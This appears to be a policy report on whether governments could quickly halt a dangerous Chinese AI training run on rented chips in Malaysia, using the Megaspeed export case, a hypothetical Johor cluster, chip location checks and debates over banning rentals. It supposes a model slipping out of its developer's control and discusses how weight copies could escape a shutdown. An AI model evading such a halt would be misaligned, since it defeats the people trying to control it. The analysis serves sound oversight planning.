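Malaysia could still lose much of its Chinese business because of those rules. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, expected projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers to have trouble getting funding.

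China can also put economic pressure on a host government. A dispute in the Netherlands showed how it might respond to action against a Chinese-owned company. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government issued an order taking control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker. Within days, China blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, and European carmakers warned that they would run short of parts. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November. Malaysia would have at least as much reason to fear retaliation, since China has been its largest trading partner since 2009 and it trades more with China, relative to the size of its economy, than the Netherlands does.

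### Dropping seven companies and stopping half the industry

Malaysia could advise operators to drop seven companies without losing much. Megaspeed was already at the center of a scandal over which Nvidia's chief executive had briefly lost his job, and few Malaysian politicians would want to defend the company. Stopping every Chinese customer's computing would be far more expensive. The table's figures are based on the rent in YTL's agreement with Speedmatrix, about $1.3 million per megawatt a year, and on industry estimates that half of Malaysia's 1,400 megawatts serves Chinese customers.

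| Action in Malaysia | Capacity | Share of 1,400 megawatts | Rent for the data halls, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne ends Speedmatrix's contracts | 18 megawatts | 1.3% | $24 million |
| YTL ends its agreement with Speedmatrix | 96 megawatts, if all of it is in use | 6.9% | $128 million |
| All computing for Chinese customers stops | About 700 megawatts | 50% | About $930 million |

The rent covers only the halls. The chips cost much more, and their owners lose money whenever the chips sit idle. At about $3.5 million for a rack of 72 chips, close to the price in Megaspeed's records, the 250,000 chips in the cluster that ByteDance shares with Oracle would cost about $12 billion. Spread over four years, that is $8 million a day. ByteDance's losses could be larger if the same machines serve TikTok's users.

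A halt would also hurt a Malaysian utility. In Malaysia Sun's *DayOne Secures Over 1GW Renewable Energy in Malaysia in Landmark TNB Partnership*, DayOne describes itself as the largest customer of Tenaga Nasional, the government-linked electricity company. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim watched the two companies sign the supply agreements announced in the article. DayOne also said its total commitment in Malaysia would reach RM28 billion by the end of 2026. Closing the halls of DayOne's Chinese customers for long would undo a policy that the prime minister had personally supported.

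An emergency halt might involve only one cluster, or even one training run. If the operator can identify the right servers, the cost to Malaysia could be closer to that of dropping Speedmatrix than of stopping all Chinese computing. But the DayOne case provides little evidence about whether such a halt would work. DayOne allowed itself up to 90 days, far too long for an emergency. The government also left the decision to operators, and nobody has reported how it would have responded if a large operator had refused.

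Malaysia would probably carry out a narrow halt against a named cluster if Washington formally asked and shared convincing evidence. It would be much less likely to stop all Chinese computing on Washington's word alone. In November 2026 it could stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing by advising companies to follow a rule that someone else had made, but it would find it harder to avoid responsibility if its own police shut down ByteDance's servers.

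### Conditions that would affect compliance

No host government has said what would persuade it to stop a running cluster. The conditions below are inferences from how these governments have behaved and what they stand to lose.

A formal request with shared evidence would probably help most. Anwar had promised Malaysia's cooperation over Megaspeed, but Johari wanted names and shipping documents before accusing anyone. In an AI emergency, Malaysian officials would similarly need the operator's name, the servers' location and some proof of the danger that they could check. Washington may have the proof only in classified form, so the governments would save time by agreeing beforehand who could receive such material and which technical experts in the region could assess it.

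A joint request from Washington and Beijing would be even more persuasive. Southeast Asia attracted data centers partly because of what Wen calls its "professed geopolitical neutrality". A host government that received the same request from both would not have to choose between them, and it would have much less reason to fear Chinese retaliation. If Beijing backed the request, the host government's help would matter most when the Chinese parent company could not or would not stop the job itself.

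Host governments would also find it easier to stop one dangerous run than all computing by Chinese companies. An order against one run would affect fewer customers and would not target Chinese companies as a group. If Washington asked Malaysia to stop Chinese developers while American companies kept running similar systems there, Malaysian officials might suspect that the purpose was to hold back a competitor. They would have less reason to suspect this if American developers stopped comparable work at the same time.

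A host government would also be more likely to agree to a halt that ended automatically after 72 hours unless the government extended it. Leaving the ByteDance and Oracle cluster idle for a week would waste about $58 million worth of its chips' useful life. The US government could afford to compensate the chips' owner for that, although ByteDance might also claim for lost business. A 90-day halt would cost about $750 million. A halt with no end date could lead tenants to stop paying rent, leave operators unable to repay their loans and make lenders avoid the country.

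Compensation might matter more to the operator who has to carry out the order than to the minister who signs it. Malaysia's constitution requires adequate compensation when the state takes or uses private property, but it is unclear whether switching off a company's servers for three days would count as either. If Washington promised in advance to cover the operator's losses, the operator would have less reason to delay the shutdown to argue about who would pay.

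American threats would probably persuade a government that wants more chips and is being asked to stop one cluster. They would be less effective if officials believed Washington would punish them anyway, or if voters saw compliance as surrender. Brazil's experience with tariffs suggests that a government may accept heavy economic losses rather than give in to a demand that touches its own courts or sovereignty. A request to send police into a data center would be closer to such a demand than the request to stop leasing space to Megaspeed was.

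## Whether an order would reach the running machines in time

American officials investigated Megaspeed for at least 22 months, and possibly almost three years, before they restricted it. An emergency halt would have to stop the machines within hours. The comparison is a little unfair, because investigators preparing for a trial have good reasons to take their time. But some of the tasks that slowed the Megaspeed case would slow a halt too, such as locating the chips and getting two governments to share what they knew.

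### The Megaspeed investigation

The Justice and Commerce Departments gave the main American dates in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, six days before the listing (Department of Justice, 2026). *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025, over possible false declarations about server purchases. Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025, according to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026).

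| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens its investigation |
| February 2025 | Singapore opens a separate investigation |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; American and Singaporean officials inspect the company and interview its chief executive |
| After June 2025 | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
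| September 2025 | Singapore asks the United States for help |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS files the rule that puts Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List |

The two departments did not explain why 17 months passed between the inspection and the listing. The New York Times reported part of the story, citing unnamed people. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel emailed the agents on the case, saying that a senior Commerce official had allowed Nvidia to contact them. The agents declined to meet. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). The email may not have caused the pause, and Commerce says it strictly followed the rules. In an emergency, officials would probably settle such a dispute faster, but they would still have to agree on which department was in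 charge.

Sharing information between governments took even longer. Fourteen months after Singapore's request, one of its ministers discussed the case with senior officials in Washington, and both sides promised to keep talking (Garekar, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, 2026). Later that month, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore was still seeking more information from the Americans (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026).

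It's also doubtful that either government knew where all the chips were. The June 2025 inspection took place in Singapore, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), while much of Megaspeed's hardware was in Malaysia. In November 2026, Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). This suggests that the company itself lacked an inventory that was both complete and trusted.

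BIS also listed Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, PT Megaspeed International, under Malaysia by mistake. Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, disputed the entry the next day, according to *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). MSFusion, another of the three companies listed under Malaysia, denied having equity links with Megaspeed, according to *M'sian firm on US trade blacklist denies equity links with S'porean entity* (The Star, 2026). The denial doesn't rule out contracts between the two companies. Two of the three Malaysian entries were therefore in dispute within a day.

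BIS could restrict these companies without knowing which machines they ran. Bot Mutiny points out that the rule doesn't identify the chips that may have reached unauthorised users or the sites involved. An emergency halt needs those details, because someone has to switch off specific servers in a particular building.

### A hypothetical halt in Johor

Suppose a Singapore operator owns 10,000 H100s in Johor, in a hall it leases from a Malaysian landlord. The Singapore unit of a Chinese AI developer rents the whole cluster. The developer's engineers in China use 8,000 of the chips to train a new model and the other 2,000 to run a public chatbot. Late on a Friday, American officials receive evidence that the developer is losing control of the model in training, though the model has not attacked anything yet.

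A week's delay would matter a great deal. Training DeepSeek's V3 on 8,000 H100s would have taken about 350 hours, or two weeks. If a new model needed the same amount of computing, a week of argument between governments would leave time for half of its training.

Nobody has timed a halt of this kind, so the times below are estimates. Each runs from the moment the government giving the order accepts the evidence.

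| Order from | What it must know | Who must agree | Time if they cooperate | Time if the operator and tenant refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | The operator and its servers | The operator | Hours to a day | Days to months, or never without Malaysia's help |
| Kuala Lumpur | The building, the operator and a legal ground to act | A minister, or the cabinet | Hours to two days | Two days to a week |
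| Beijing | The developer and the training run | The developer's executives | Less than an hour | Days of pressure on the parent company, with no way into the building |

#### An order from Washington

American officials start with the name of the Chinese developer and need to find out which company operates the machines it rents. Nvidia might be able to identify the operator from its sales records within hours, unless the operator bought its servers through other companies.

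A BIS official could telephone the operator in Singapore that night. The operator's managers would want to know what law they were breaking and who would pay if the tenant sued. If they agreed to help, their engineers could use the servers' maintenance computers to cut power to the 1,000 servers doing the training and leave on the 250 that run the chatbot. That would take minutes if the operator knew which servers did what. When a tenant runs its own scheduler, the operator may not know, and would then have to ask the tenant or switch off all 1,250.

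If the managers refused, Washington could put more pressure on them with a temporary denial order. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue one for up to 180 days to prevent an "imminent violation" of its regulations. Such orders usually forbid a company to take part in transactions involving American-controlled items, and BIS could argue that this covers renting out the chips. But BIS would first have to show that a violation was imminent, which it might be able to do if the operator had no licence for the rental and the 90-day period for existing customers was over. If the operator had a licence, BIS would have to suspend or revoke it first.

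The landlord would be a poor substitute for the operator. It could cut power at the hall's breakers within minutes, but it would risk a lawsuit from its customer and might also shut down other companies' servers in the same hall. DayOne had strong commercial reasons to drop Megaspeed, yet still allowed it up to 90 days. The Malaysian electricity and network companies would probably do nothing without an order from their own government.

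Washington could also contact the tenant. The Singapore unit may be just a few people who sign contracts and pay bills, with no access to the training run. Its parent has that access, but Beijing might already have forbidden Chinese companies to comply with such American restrictions. If both the operator and the tenant refused, American officials would have to ask Malaysia.

#### An order from Kuala Lumpur

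Malaysian officials would need an address before they could send anyone. They may have no permit file for these chips, because Malaysia doesn't require a permit to import them. Customs declarations might help, since giving customs false information about such goods is a serious offence (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). But an import declaration would lead them to the operator, not the developer in China. Under Malaysia's planned monitoring law, they might learn where the chips are and how many there are, but probably not who is renting them.

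They would then have to decide whether to believe the Americans, which could easily take longer than all the later steps. MITI responded to the Entity List announcement in one day, but that is a poor guide to how long this decision would take, because MITI only had to give advice about published names. Here, someone would have to judge a technical claim about an unfinished model, probably from classified evidence, at a weekend.

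Once persuaded, a minister could suspend the operator's cloud licence on public safety grounds, if the operator has one and the king has authorised the minister to act. If the operator doesn't need a licence because it rents to a single tenant, the government might have to use an emergency ordinance, which requires the cabinet to meet. Police in Johor could reach the building within hours of an order.

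At that point police could act without the landlord's consent, but they would need its electricians to shut off both the main supply and the backup power. If the government instead had the utility cut the grid supply and sent no one inside, the backup generators might keep the cluster running for a day or two on stored fuel.

Singapore could help because the operator and the tenant's unit are both Singapore companies. Singapore's police could ask the operator's managers to switch off the servers from their office. But the model hasn't attacked any computers, so a minister would have little basis for ordering the managers to do so under the Cybersecurity Act. Singapore's government would also have to judge the same evidence as Malaysia's government would.

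#### An order from Beijing

Chinese officials would need only the developer's name and enough detail for its executives to recognise the training run, not the address of the machines. An official could call the chief executive, who could have the engineer on duty cancel the training and leave the chatbot running.

The delay would come before anyone telephoned the order. If American officials had the evidence, they would have to decide whether to show it to Beijing, and doing so could reveal how they got it. Chinese officials might suspect the Americans of trying to sabotage a competitor. If the developer's own engineers had raised the alarm, Beijing could act much faster, and the company might stop the run without waiting for an order.

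If the engineers' commands no longer worked, the developer would have to ask the operator to cut the power. A careful operator would check that the request came from someone entitled to make it, since a rival or a criminal could send the same message. The check might take ten minutes if the two companies had agreed on a contact in advance, but if the developer had only a general support address, it could take until Monday for a request sent over the weekend.

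The operator could also confirm to Washington that the run had stopped on its servers, because switching off 1,000 fully loaded servers would lower its meter readings by about 10 megawatts. Those readings would be better evidence than the developer's word, but they wouldn't show whether the developer had started the same run elsewhere.

The fastest reliable way to halt a run would therefore be for the developer renting the machines to cancel it, and for the operator then to disconnect the cluster from outside networks and switch it off. If the operator cut the network first, the developer could no longer cancel the run from China. If the operator waited too long, someone could copy the model's files out of the data center. An abrupt power cut would also erase whatever was in the chips' memory, including evidence that investigators might want. None of these problems is hard to solve, but people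 are unlikely to solve them well if they first speak to each other during an emergency.

### What remains after the machines stop

Cutting the power doesn't erase the files saved on the cluster's storage drives. Police could seal or seize the drives, but the developer may already have copies. Sending a trillion-weight model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than half an hour. In the Johor case, the developer could therefore send out a copy before any government's order arrived, except perhaps one from Beijing.

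Resuming training takes a larger file than running the model, because the file must also include the running averages that the training program uses to adjust the weights. With a common training method, a full checkpoint needs about 14 bytes per weight, compared with two for running the model. For a trillion weights that is 14 terabytes, which the same connection could carry in a little over three hours. Developers have ordinary reasons to make such copies, since a fire could otherwise destroy weeks of work.

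The developer could then look for another foreign operator or use chips in China, where ChinaTalk counted about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The 8,000 H100s in the Johor case equal less than half a percent of that. Nvidia chips account for nearly 900,000 of the H100-equivalents in China, based on adding up ChinaTalk's figures for individual products and assuming that almost all the smuggled chips are Nvidia's. Moving the run to Nvidia chips would be easier than moving it to Huawei's, which use different software.

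Most of these chips are already busy, scattered or poorly suited to one large run. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, but each has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of an H100. The developer would need about 53,000 H20s, connected by fast links, to replace its Johor cluster. Nvidia wouldn't repair smuggled chips, and according to ChinaTalk, it's unclear how well they work in large clusters. A big developer with its own data centers might resume within days, while a startup that had rented all its computing power might need months.

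A finished model is much harder to contain. At two bytes a weight, a trillion-weight model fits in the memory of four servers with eight H100s each. Those 32 chips could keep a dangerous model running, though only for a limited number of users. They are far below the threshold of about 760 H100s at which the remote access rule applies, and would use about as much electricity as a small office building. If the developer had published the weights, as Chinese companies often do, thousands of people might have copies, and no order to the developer could recall them.

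A halt in Johor could delay the developer in the middle of a training run, when the model is unfinished and needs thousands of linked chips. To make the halt last, governments would have to stop the developer from resuming at its other sites. They would also have to secure the copies of the model they could find and keep checking, though they could never prove that they had found them all.

### Proposals that would shorten the delay

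In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a customer identification rule for American cloud companies and foreign companies that resell their services. It would have required them to record who owns or controls each customer, and to report foreign customers training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department never finished the rule. ChinaTalk acknowledges that collecting such data could invade customers' privacy and expose cloud companies to excessive liability.

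The proposal would not have covered the Singapore operator in the Johor case, which rents out its own machines. ChinaTalk suggests filling that gap by making Nvidia tell the US government who uses computing power at neoclouds based outside the United States, particularly in Southeast Asia. Under either proposal, knowing a customer's name would save officials part of the first day, but they would still need a current list of the servers each customer uses, which only the operator can keep.

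In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required American companies to report every quarter on clusters capable of more than 100 million trillion operations a second. That is about 101,000 H100 chips, at 990 trillion operations a second each. The Johor cluster is a tenth of that size, so it would not have had to be reported even if its owner were American. BIS did not complete the rule, which relied on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

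A lower threshold would catch more of the rented clusters but burden more companies. Many operators regard the size and location of their clusters as trade secrets, and a government register of these details would be a valuable target for spies. For an emergency halt, the register would have to include a phone number that someone answers at night, and a number reported only quarterly could easily be out of date.

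Location checks on the chips themselves would help when the paperwork was wrong. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described one method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted server sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so:

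greatest possible distance = 200 kilometres × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

If a chip replied to a server in Singapore within one millisecond, it would have to be within about 100 kilometres, a range that includes much of Johor. A chip in Shantou, in southern China, would take about 33 milliseconds to reply. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. Officials could use this check to do part of the work of the Megaspeed lawyers' census in minutes.

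Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported advanced chips. The bill lapses in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had built location software customers could choose to install, but it has opposed building remote shutdown controls into its chips. It mainly worries that hackers could exploit any such control, and foreign customers might stop trusting chips that report to Washington. A location check would not reveal who was renting the chip or what it was computing.

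In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute say that before governments could halt dangerous AI work together, they would have to know where the chips are, monitor what large clusters are doing, control the production of new chips and keep model files from spreading. The institute is a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the creation of superhuman AI. The paper makes a good case for starting early, since nobody could build most of this during an emergency. But much of the monitoring technology is immature, and governments could misuse it to watch ordinary companies and researchers.

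In November 2025, the institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Member countries, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3, and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which fill two servers, would have to be in a declared and monitored site.

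Under that treaty, inspectors would already know about the Johor cluster, and the developer could not lawfully resume the run in China or Indonesia. At the speed assumed above, the cluster would reach the training limit in four to five days, so monitors would have to check its work at least that often. No government has adopted the draft, which would require Washington and Beijing to give up AI development they consider vital to their economies and armed forces, and to let others inspect their most sensitive data centers. A government or company could still cheat by leaving chips out of its declarations or misdescribing their work. The limits are strict partly because, if everyone else had stopped, a violator would need to hide only a small cluster to gain an advantage.

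## Whether banning rentals makes a later halt easier or harder

In the Johor case, the developer could resume its run in China, where neither American nor Malaysian officials could stop it. If the remote access rule pushes Chinese companies out of foreign data centers, their work could move to China before any emergency begins. But it could also leave a developer without enough chips to train the dangerous model at all. Knowing who could order a halt doesn't settle which outcome is more likely.

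### The case for keeping rentals

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, Heim and Egan (2023) told BIS that cloud computing offers "greater flexibility and precision" than export controls on physical chips. A cloud company can refuse one customer, limit how many chips another gets, or end a customer's access overnight, none of which a government can do once it has let a chip leave the country.

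In August 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) proposed renting out computing power instead, because access "can be shut off at any stage" and every renewal would be a chance to negotiate, whereas a buyer replaces its chips only every three to four years. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that renting would give Washington more lasting leverage, because Huawei is working on ways to run Nvidia's software on other chips and so selling chips to China won't keep the country dependent for long. A January 2026 op-ed in DC Journal argued that "recall is a fantasy" for exported chips, while cloud companies can cut off anyone who breaks the rules.

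Rentals may also help American intelligence agencies. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Noah Tan (2026) notes that US law lets these agencies collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. The companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but they have the technical means to do so. Tan also notes that if Washington cuts Chinese companies off for a modest gain now, it can't threaten to do so later, when their AI becomes more dangerous.

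Nvidia also wants Chinese developers to keep using American computing power, but mainly for commercial reasons. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) quotes the company's view that the United States can't win the AI race "unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide". Nvidia has argued that broad access ties foreign developers to American technology. This dependence takes effect over years and wouldn't stop a training run immediately.

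The argument for leverage is strongest when an American company runs the machines. RAND's examples were Amazon and Microsoft, which would keep possession of the chips. Oracle's cluster with ByteDance fits that description fairly well, but Megaspeed doesn't. After inspecting Megaspeed, Washington took 17 months just to restrict its supplies.

Long contracts also weaken RAND's point about renewals. Noah Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new computing power for five to seven years. By RAND's figures, a company that buys chips would have to buy new ones before one renting on such a contract would have to renew it.

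American cloud companies don't necessarily tell Washington much, either. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, this came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Rentals are easier to inspect than data centers in China, but cases like this can still go unnoticed if nobody checks.

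### The case for a ban

In a 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party recommended that Congress "prohibit Chinese entities from having cloud access". It found that Chinese companies train their most advanced models on American chips abroad. It concluded that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without foreign cloud computing, imported equipment and memory, and capabilities copied from American models.

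If that is even partly right, rentals help create the danger that a halt is meant to address. A government that switches off a rented cluster can't disable a model that the tenant has already trained and downloaded, so preventing the training would be more reliable than trying to interrupt it in time. King suggested in May 2026 that even a modest share of American cloud computing could be raising China's AI computing power by more than 60%, so removing it could have a large effect.

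Representative Michael Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls, according to Noah Tan. Chris McGuire's view that Chinese companies shouldn't train their best models on American chips also supports a ban, though McGuire has mainly objected to purchases by Chinese subsidiaries.

Supporters of a ban can also point out that nobody has tried to halt a rented training run, so the first attempt would probably come in an emergency. A ban takes effect under normal conditions, when officials have time to correct mistakes.

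This doesn't quite answer the argument for leverage, because governments could test their control without banning anything. For example, BIS could license a rental on condition that the operator practise disconnecting the tenant twice a year. A ban also gives companies months to find a way around it, while an emergency order would take them by surprise.

### How much work would have to move

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a halt against a rented cluster would succeed with probability *p*. Without a ban, a share 1 − *p* of the rented computing is, on average, beyond anyone's control. Suppose a ban moves a share *m* of the work to places where a halt would fail, and companies give up the rest. The ban then reduces uncontrolled computing only if:

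*m* < 1 − *p*

If a halt would work 80% of the time, a ban on rentals helps only if less than 20% of the work moves out of reach. That threshold rises to 70% if a halt would work only 30% of the time. The case against a ban is therefore stronger for Oracle's machines, which staff in Texas may be able to switch off, than for those of a neocloud that has already lost its access to American chips.

Some of the work may move to other foreign operators, where a halt would be as likely to succeed as before. If a share *h* moves there, the condition becomes *m* < (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*). With *p* at 50% and *h* at 40%, the ban reduces uncontrolled computing only if less than 30% of the work moves out of reach.

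| Where the work goes | Signs that it has gone there | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Rising prices for Nvidia chips in China; large training runs on Chinese chips | Beijing |
| Other foreign data centers | Chinese contracts in new countries, or many rentals just below the rule's limit | The operator, the host government and sometimes Washington |
| American data centers | Chinese contracts with cloud companies inside the United States | Washington |
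| Nowhere | Later or smaller models, while foreign clusters find other tenants | Nobody needs to |

If a rental ban moved work to China, stopping it later would depend on whether the Chinese government was willing to act. Chinese officials would have more control over a cluster in Inner Mongolia than over one in Johor, because they could enter the building, question the engineers and cut the power. People who trust the Chinese government to stop a dangerous run therefore have less reason to worry about the move. But if only the US government would order a halt, its order would not stop any of the work that had moved to China.

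The ban could also make Beijing less willing to cooperate. In 2025, China restricted rare earth exports after Washington extended its export controls to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms on its restricted lists. American tariffs were also rising at the time. Noah Tan expects cloud restrictions to provoke retaliation too, and China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures over the remote access rule. A dispute like that would make it harder for American officials to share evidence with China about a dangerous run.

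Work could also move into the United States. Before the rule existed, Noah Tan warned that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American data centers instead. Supplying chips to a data center in the United States isn't normally an export, so the rule probably leaves that option open. That would make an emergency halt easier, since American officials could go to the building. But Chinese companies seem to have avoided American data centers partly because of the intelligence risk, so few may choose them.

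The calculation treats all computing as equally dangerous, which makes a ban look better than it is. A company that lost a third of its chips would probably protect the training of its best model and give up less valuable work, such as generating advertising videos. ByteDance could move its next training run to Nvidia chips in China, run more of its chatbot on Chinese chips and delay something else. Total computing would fall, but the work most likely to need halting would move to China.

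However, the largest training runs need a great many linked chips, so a developer that lost a foreign cluster the size of ByteDance and Oracle's might find no replacement in China, even if the country had enough chips in total. That cluster may have 625,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

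### What companies did in November 2026

Before Washington announced the rule, Chinese companies tried to rent more computing power. The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) reported on 12 November, citing three unnamed people, that some had contacted data center operators abroad about reserving Nvidia chips. Smaller AI developers were considering approaching Southeast Asia's large rental companies. They feared that the scandal over Jensen Huang would lead Washington to tighten its rules, which it did four days later.

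The rush shows that these companies did not think they could easily replace foreign chips at home, which supports the committee's view that rentals matter to them. It also shows that a ban announced or widely expected in advance can increase rentals for a while. There is no public count of how many contracts the companies signed in time.

Suppliers had begun to restrict rentals before the government did. The Financial Times reported on 3 November that Nvidia was telling cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia's sales staff passed on the requirement verbally, according to five people, and it applied only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report at the time.

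After the rule took effect, some sellers of Nvidia chips went further than the rule and refused to supply neoclouds that would rent any of the resulting capacity to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report that cited two people (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). The rule allows rentals below its limit and lets operators apply for licences above it. If other sellers also refuse, Chinese companies may lose rentals that Washington would have permitted, including licensed ones whose operators had agreed to obey an American halt.

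By 26 November, owners had put thousands of B300 chips up for sale, many of them meant for data centers serving Chinese companies. Asian data centers were looking for American customers, and B300 rents had fallen by about 7% in a month. This suggests that the chips' owners expected to lose Chinese business and find other tenants or buyers, which fits the prediction that some Chinese work will not happen on these machines. But rents also tend to fall as newer chips appear. The number of chips is also small, since even 10,000 B300s would equal only about 25,000 H100s, or 2.5% of what Chinese companies probably rent abroad.

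Some of the hardware may go to countries where it would be harder to switch off. A Chinese reseller offered Russian buyers B300 servers stored in Malaysia and claimed they were ready to ship (Amir, 2026, *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*). A vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Both accounts rest on sellers' claims rather than shipping records. But if a server did move from Malaysia to Russia, Washington and Kuala Lumpur would have no control over it, and Beijing would have little.

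### Black-market prices

Prices inside China rose before the rule. On 9 November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price of a B300 "rack" at $2.8 million. On 26 November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported asking prices of up to $3.4 million for a server, five to six times the American price.

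The two prices are probably for the same kind of machine. Dividing $3.4 million by five or six gives an American price of $570,000 to $680,000, which is plausible for a server with eight chips but too low for a full rack of 72 chips. A rack costs more than $3 million even when a company buys it legally. If both prices are for the same kind of machine, the price rose by up to 21% in 17 days, although a highest asking price isn't directly comparable with an earlier quotation.

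Supporters of a ban can read these prices as a sign that chips are scarce in China and hard to smuggle. If traders could easily move them from Malaysia, the extra supply would lower prices. But the high prices also give traders a strong reason to try. A smuggler who sells servers for five times the purchase price could lose four out of five and still recover the cost of the hardware.

Prices alone can't settle this argument, because a shortage would raise them whether or not smuggling was growing. Evidence of how much was being supplied, legally and by smugglers, would be more useful. If the price stayed high while investigators found few new shipments, the work probably wouldn't be moving to smuggled chips. If the price fell again without a large increase in legal supply, smugglers might have met the demand.

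### How much smugglers could replace

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines estimates from two methods and excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

One method started with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It subtracted for allegations that might be false and for chips that might never have reached China, then added for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and it gave a median of 530,000. The other method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each probably sold, and gave 700,000.

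Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies diverting chips, and Epoch AI allowed that none of the missing 50,000 may have reached China.

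The Megaspeed allegation is a reason to doubt that rented chips stay where outsiders can reach them. If it is true, a company that rented computing power to Alibaba was also a source of smuggled hardware, and a ban that put such operators out of business might reduce smuggling. But it might also leave them with servers they couldn't rent out but could sell to a buyer in Shenzhen for several times what they paid.

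Smuggling grew quickly while renting was still legal. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power rises from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Even at the 2025 rate, smugglers would need about two years to replace the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent. Many of the chips would also arrive in small batches, which are less useful for a large training run than a complete cluster.

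The closest precedent is April to July 2025, when Washington stopped sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in those months, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. China had imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban. Smuggling could have made up for a substantial part of a few months' lost imports. Some of the smuggling would have happened without the ban, and Alibaba and ByteDance were also moving training to Southeast Asia over the same period. Companies now have much less room to do that, so the next restriction could lead to more smuggling or leave more work undone.

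### Huawei chips and licensed Nvidia chips

DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode, but it did not say what share of traffic that was. This is good evidence that Chinese chips can run a finished model for many users, but weak evidence about whether they can train one. Of 103 Chinese AI models from 2024, developers trained 100 on American hardware, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*.

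Huawei can help a developer bring training back to China even without a good training chip. A developer that moves its chatbot to Huawei's Ascend chips can train models on the Nvidia chips this frees up.

To replace the computing power that its companies rent abroad, China would need to make enough chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites American officials' estimate that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, and describes Huawei's leading chip that year as comparable to an Nvidia H100. At that rate, Huawei would need five years to replace the rented computing power. Production has probably grown since, but the committee found that China's main memory maker had not yet begun mass production of the fast memory these chips require.

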